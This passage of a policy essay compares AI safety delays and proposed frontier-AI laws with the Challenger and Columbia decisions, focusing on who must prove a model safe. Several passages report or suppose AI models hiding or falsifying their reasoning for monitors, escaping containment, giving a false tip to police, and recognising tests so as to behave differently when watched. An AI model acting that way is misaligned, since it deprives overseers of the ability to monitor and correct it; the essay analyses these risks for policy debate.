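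These two requests conflict. Chip restrictions help the United States keep a lead, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down alone. But they give China less reason to join an agreement, since stopping while it is behind would keep it behind. Amodei accepts the tension and wants to pursue both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start on the trust an agreement requires.

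Senior Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, head of a state-backed research institute, wanted evidence and markets to decide the pace, and proposed treating AI safety like civil aviation safety.

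Taken literally, Gong's comparison would set a much stricter standard than Amodei's, since no developer of a frontier model could meet the requirements for certifying an airliner today. Gao's rule has a practical weakness because, as the panel's moderator, Xue Lan, warned, companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits. Still, both men accept that some systems need strict rules, which leaves room for negotiation.

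How much American restraint would help China is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If it wouldn't, the prize for building alone is much smaller than in the game, and waiting is easier.

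### What the time is for

A delay makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to resolve an objection. If a developer spends the time buying chips and improving its algorithms, the delay may even make things worse, because the next model will be a bigger jump from the last one and lessons from earlier failures will apply less well.

Earlier pauses worked best when people knew what they were waiting for. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had changed specific software and shown that the change worked. The American pause on flu experiments lasted three years and ended with a risk estimate whose upper end was 50 times its lower end. The scientists had spent that time on a question that more study of the same data couldn't settle, and they still disagreed when they resumed work.

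Anthropic's delay falls somewhere between these. According to Faisal, the company is using it to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues and to clean up its reinforcement learning data. Staff can count how many security issues remain in January, but nobody has a similar count for alignment. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, but without a stated test, an outsider can't tell what would satisfy it.

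*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company is also trying out a fixed wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests, and the wait adds a check before internal deployment, which most earlier rules lacked. It is probably too short to discover a fault that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI began its wide investigation 54 days after its agents first reached the internet, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about Claude's false tip for 81 days. Unless monitoring has become much faster since the summer, a 14-day wait would run out before either company knew it had a problem.

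## Who decides that an objection has been answered, and who must prove it

A safety delay ends when somebody decides that the evidence is good enough to continue. An organisation can have rules about who must supply that evidence and still reverse the burden of proof in a single meeting, without changing the rules. NASA did this twice with the space shuttle. Its procedures required engineers and contractors to show that each flight was ready. But in 1986, with a launch waiting, and in 2003, with a crew in orbit, worried engineers found that they had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

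### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close a gap quickly, which would let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. They expected the rings to be at about 29°F in the morning.

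Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the Thiokol engineers' data were inconclusive because gas had leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 53 degrees, but also on one at 75 degrees. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said the recommendation not to launch appalled him, but that he wouldn't go against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The next day a joint failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight.

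Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, that they had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said that they couldn't prove absolutely that the motor wouldn't work. The evidence hadn't changed during the evening, but the burden of proof had moved to the engineers. The standard was close to certainty, and the launch would go ahead if they fell short.

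Better evidence was available. The engineers had compared only the flights on which they had found damage. The commission looked at all 24 for which it had data. Of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or warmer, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F or colder had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1/300

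This is strong evidence that cold made damage more likely, but it doesn't show that a joint would fail completely, since none had. Engineers who had to prove the launch unsafe might have lost the argument even with the full table. Anyone who had to prove it safe would have had almost no case, because there had been no flight below 53 degrees.

The commission also found that the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. Mulloy and his colleagues considered it settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation.

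### How damaged seals came to seem normal

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people had mostly followed the rules, and that the rules had led them step by step to accept a dangerous design. She called this process the **normalization of deviance**. She rejected the explanation that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep a schedule.

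The designers intended that hot gas never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They identified a likely cause, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. They then treated similar damage on later flights as within their experience. When worse damage appeared in 1985, they analysed that too and widened the range they considered acceptable. Each time, someone with authority approved the decision. In July 1985, NASA formally made the seal problem a constraint on launches, and Mulloy then waived that constraint before each flight.

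Engineers had been reassured that the rings had eroded only a third of the way to the point of failure, which they described as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry, the design is wrong.

A staged approach can go wrong in the same way, because it also widens a limit after a series of successes. The risk depends on what those successes tested. The Starship flights before a tower catch included a rehearsal of the manoeuvre, but the shuttle's earlier flights gave little evidence of how an O-ring would behave at 29 degrees.

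Vaughan's account also makes the reversal on the eve of the launch look less deliberate. NASA's booster managers were used to questioning contractors severely, and they believed they were being as rigorous as usual that night. Such questioning protects the crew when a contractor recommends a launch, but it makes a launch more likely when the contractor recommends a delay. An organisation that demands solid data from everybody can therefore reverse the burden of proof without noticing. NASA today expects dissenters to bring a well-supported argument, so some of this danger remains.

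### Columbia and the missing photographs

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't see whether it had damaged the wing. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the possible damage to the shuttle Columbia, none through the formal channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked around for anyone with a mandatory requirement for the pictures. She found nobody and ended the effort on January 22, 2003. To establish a requirement, the engineers had to show that the damage might endanger the crew, but they needed the pictures to show that. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, described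 them as "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", the reverse of NASA's usual practice.

Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model that earlier staff had calibrated on pieces of debris about 1/400 the volume of the foam. They reported that the shuttle could probably return safely, and the caveats in their report got weaker as it moved up the organisation. On February 1 hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

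The pictures would have taken little effort to get, and they might have helped save the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had learned of the damage early in the flight. It concluded that sending the shuttle *Atlantis* to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible. The managers were only deciding whether to take pictures, yet they applied a standard of proof that would have been demanding even for a decision to end the mission.

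Before the Columbia accident, NASA managers had also repeated the pattern Vaughan found in the Challenger case, in which they came to accept a known deviation as normal. The shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris to strike it, but foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan helped the Columbia Accident Investigation Board write its comparison of the two accidents. The board recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements, and of all waivers from them, to an independent authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. That recommendation led to NASA's independent Technical Authorities.

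### Doubts inside the AI companies

Some employees of AI companies now describe a dispute similar to the one Thiokol's engineers faced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning from the people and software monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

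Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use and selling only products built with them. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the proposal to keep models in-house by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training, that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

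Anonymous accounts can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The accounts also mix general unease that models have become too powerful with specific reports, such as that a particular model writes cover stories for its monitors. A specific report is an open objection because somebody can investigate whether it is true. Anthropic is right that keeping a model inside the company doesn't resolve the objection about cover stories, since a model that deceives its monitors endangers the company first.

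In their replies, neither company explains who decides internally that such an objection has been answered, or what an employee can do if the answer seems wrong. At NASA, the engineers' objection went no further than the people who wanted to launch. An employee who talks to the press may have no formal way to take an objection past such people, or may not trust the one that exists.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. It also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not require developers to prove to any such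 standard that their models are safe.

### Outsiders with the access of employees

Placing outside evaluators in the company could stop an objection from getting lost before it reaches leadership. In September, Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as employees, and by the end of November Amodei reported that they had started work. The accord that six companies signed at the White House recommends similar steps. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei now wants the law to require such measures, arguing that it is otherwise "difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say about their safety".

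An outside evaluator embedded at Thiokol would have heard the engineers object the night before the Challenger launch and could have called the officials who never learned of the dispute. On the 737 MAX, the people who acted for the regulator inside Boeing were Boeing employees, who had more reason than outsiders to fear for their careers if they reported something.

But an evaluator who can only report still has to persuade somebody else to stop. If the company's managers or the government require proof of danger, the evaluator faces the same burden that Boisjoly did. Anthropic also granted this access voluntarily and has redacted evidence from outside reviews before, so the public may learn less than the evaluators do. People who work beside a team for months may also get used to the same deviations the team has. Rotating the evaluators might help, but new ones would lack some of the knowledge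 that makes evaluators useful.

### Five sets of rules

Governments could put the burden of proof on developers by law. Two sets of rules are already in force, and the others are still proposals.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to approve or refuse a model.

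The European Union's AI Act requires more: developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer writes criteria for acceptable risk, adds a margin for uncertainty, and proceeds only if it determines that the model meets the criteria with that margin. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

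In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main AI safety bill in the US Congress. It would require independent evaluators, licensed and held to federal standards, to assess companies' models and practices (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would replace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, but leave states free to protect children. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both chambers that month.

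Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which Politico published on October 16 after a leak. Amodei's November 30 essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back dangerous models. Many of the essay's terms are still unsettled because it isn't a bill.

| | Who supplies the evidence? | To what standard? | Who decides? | If the evidence is inconclusive |
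|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer | Whatever its own framework requires | The developer | The model ships |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Acceptable risk under the developer's criteria, with a safety margin | The developer first; the Commission can overrule it | Under the code, the developer holds the model back |
| FRONTIER Act (before Congress) | The developer and licensed evaluators | Federal standards govern the evaluators | The government has an easier route to blocking than under Anthropic's draft | The model probably ships unless the government acts |
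| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | The Commerce Department, to block a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | A federal court | The model ships |
| Amodei's November principles (an outline) | The developer, auditors and embedded evaluators | Safety and security must keep up with capabilities | The government, by a procedure not yet settled | Unclear |

Each standard in this table is either set by the developer or very hard for a government to meet. Only the European code makes holding back the written default, and it leaves the first judgement to the company that wants to sell the model.

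A deadline can also change the default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework in which a government centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The centre couldn't block a model even if it did finish. How strict such a rule is depends on how well the agency is staffed. The American default for new drugs worked in much the same way before 1962.

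### From an aviation regulator to a federal court

The leaked draft caused particular anger because Anthropic had seemed to want something much stricter. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulating them the way the FAA regulates aircraft. It said a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high standards of safety. Under such a rule, as with an aircraft's type certificate, a developer with inconclusive evidence hasn't met the standard and can't release its model.

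But the essay's own proposals had already begun to shift the burden of proof to those who want to block a release. Amodei would let the government block a model if someone determines, in light of an outside assessment, that it presents unacceptable risks. If the evidence is inconclusive, nobody can determine that, and the release goes ahead. The companion framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, similarly covers blocking models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It also suggests that lawmakers could start with lighter regulation and adapt it later.

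Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes those dangers worse, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He argued that a government that can stop any model for any reason could use the threat to punish a company it dislikes.

The October draft went much further in protecting developers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. As Hashim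 notes, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Anthropic pointed out that it had taken the thresholds from California law. SB 53 does use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the risks that a developer must plan for and report, whereas the draft uses them to define what the government must prove before it can stop anything. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which is much harder to satisfy than SB 53's standard of a "foreseeable and material" risk. A fault that might let a model escape at some point in the next two years could be material today without being imminent.

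Critics had three main complaints about how the draft would work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model (*B* in the *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule) but had no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving it on sale (*L*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators needed no licence and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Others complained that the bill would stop states from making stronger rules while giving the Commerce Department no way to strengthen the federal ones.

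Hashim thinks the draft handles company security, escapes from containment and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act does, but he judges it much weaker overall. He thinks it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would also prevent state courts from suspending a model to avert a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic first responded that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, the company promised to revise the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement responding to the criticism by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. He said that the wording on state laws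 needed to change and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

Cimino conceded less on the burden of proof. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. But he considered the power to halt a model substantial and open to abuse, so he thought courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never use the power.

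Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, answered that the comparison with workplaces fails because a frontier model could cause harm that nobody can undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that a judge can stop an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer, so Cimino's example is closer to Mowshowitz's proposal than to the draft. Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse this power, but he prefers a formal procedure, which a company could quickly challenge, to the improvised pressure he says the government has already used.

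Amodei gave his own account in a December 7 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He said some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as legislative language. He wrote that his staff had made the mistakes of packaging the text in a way that made it look like a complete bill and having it override too much state law. He took responsibility for both mistakes, although he hadn't read the draft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports. He said Anthropic would support all five November principles.

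He didn't concede that going to court was a mistake. In the post, he argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't need to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving things too easily. An agency that has to justify its decisions, for instance to a judge, often becomes more rigorous, so a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice, and vice versa. He also asks critics not to assume that every such disagreement reflects Anthropic's commercial interests, because a company that trains and releases models learns things about how a rule would work.

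Amodei's argument has some merit. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX without persuading any judge, yet it approved the aircraft with little understanding of the software that later caused two crashes. But his argument concerns how carefully an agency reasons, and the critics mainly worry about what happens when careful reasoning doesn't settle the question. A law could require an agency to explain its decision in detail and let the developer appeal to a court, but still keep the model off the market during the appeal. American drug regulation works roughly this way. The FDA must give reasons for refusing a drug, and the company can challenge them, but it can't sell the drug in the meantime. Such a law would give Amodei the discipline he wants without making the government prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

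### The charge of regulatory capture

**Regulatory capture** occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Critics have made the charge against Anthropic from opposite directions.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. According to EconoTimes, he argues that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, who can't afford large compliance departments. Such rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Anthropic's June framework partly answers this objection, since it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Start-ups below both limits would be exempt, but a company just above either one would probably find the rules more of a burden than Anthropic would.

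Safety advocates suspect Anthropic of wanting rules too weak to restrain it. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who wrote that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it worries that the government will be unable to enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic has a particular reason for that fear, since it has been in conflict with the Trump administration. An honest worry about political abuse and a commercial wish to avoid being stopped would lead to very similar drafts, so readers can't tell from the text alone which mattered more.

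In his December post, Amodei rejects both versions. He writes that he read economists' work on capture while negotiating over California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics make almost no sense when they apply the idea to AI. He says Anthropic has consistently sought the strongest law that could pass. He thinks safety advocates misread the politics of SB 1047 and, by pushing for too much, helped create a lasting coalition against regulation. Advocates could reply that a company's estimate of what can pass is hard to separate from its estimate of what it could accept, particularly when other companies' opposition is one of the obstacles.

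Karpf asks the more basic question of whether the industry should police itself at all. A company can contribute expertise to a law without deciding the law's default. It knows far more than Congress about what a test can detect, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept when the test detects nothing. Legislators don't need to settle Anthropic's motives to see that the company shouldn't set that level of risk.

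The November essay is closer to what the critics wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with two points Amodei makes alongside the five principles: federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. But he complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. The essay has made less progress politically, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

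### One inconclusive model under each rule

Suppose a large American developer has trained a model that can run research projects for weeks without help. In 1,000 tests it never tried to escape or to interfere with its monitors, but its written reasoning identified 900 of them as tests. By the 3/*n* rule, the other 100 show only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 percent of the cases it treats as real. Nobody has seen the model do any harm, but outside evaluators conclude that they can't tell whether the developer could keep control of it.

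Under SB 53, the developer can release the model unless its own framework requires stronger evidence of control. It must publish its risk assessment and must not mislead the public about it, so it can't claim to have shown that the model is safe. If it breaks the law by releasing the model against its framework, the penalty is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law fully covers.

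Under the European code, the developer should hold the model back, because it can't determine that the risk is acceptable with a margin for uncertainty. But the developer writes its own criteria, and if they require only that tests haven't revealed an attempt to escape, the model passes. The Commission would then have to notice the weakness and intervene. The developer could also sell the model in the United States while holding it back in Europe.

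The FRONTIER Act would at least inform the government of the evaluators' doubts, in a report by people who must meet federal standards. Since the bill seems to block dangerous models rather than license safe ones, the model would probably ship unless officials decided the doubts were serious enough to act on.

The result is clearest under Anthropic's draft. Evaluators must tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they haven't found one. If Commerce went to court anyway, it could prove that the model recognises tests and that nobody knows how it behaves outside them, but not that a catastrophe was imminent. The judge would weigh that uncertainty against the definite cost of taking a popular product off the market, and the model would ship.

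In his November principles, which Deutscher quotes, Amodei wants the government to block models that cross capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". That wording leaves open who must prove the improvement. This model has probably crossed a threshold, and the developer says its safeguards have improved to match, but the evaluators can't confirm it. The model waits if the developer must demonstrate the improvement, but ships if the government must demonstrate that there was none. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were more definite in a post published a few hours after Amodei's, which Deutscher also quotes. They wrote that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", and under a law with that wording the model would wait.

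All this concerns release, and in most cases the developer could use the model to write code and run experiments while the argument went on. SB 53 requires the developer to report the risks of this use but not to stop it. Amodei's principles would go further, requiring a risk assessment before a company begins developing a new model or deploys one internally, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. That wait, unlike Anthropic's 14 days, would have given OpenAI time to start investigating its escaping agents.

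If the legislature has not assigned the burden of proof, opponents of a model can still sue, but the burden then falls on them. Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs have to prove their case with whatever evidence they can obtain from the companies. With evidence like that in the example, they would probably lose, and the companies would continue building the models.
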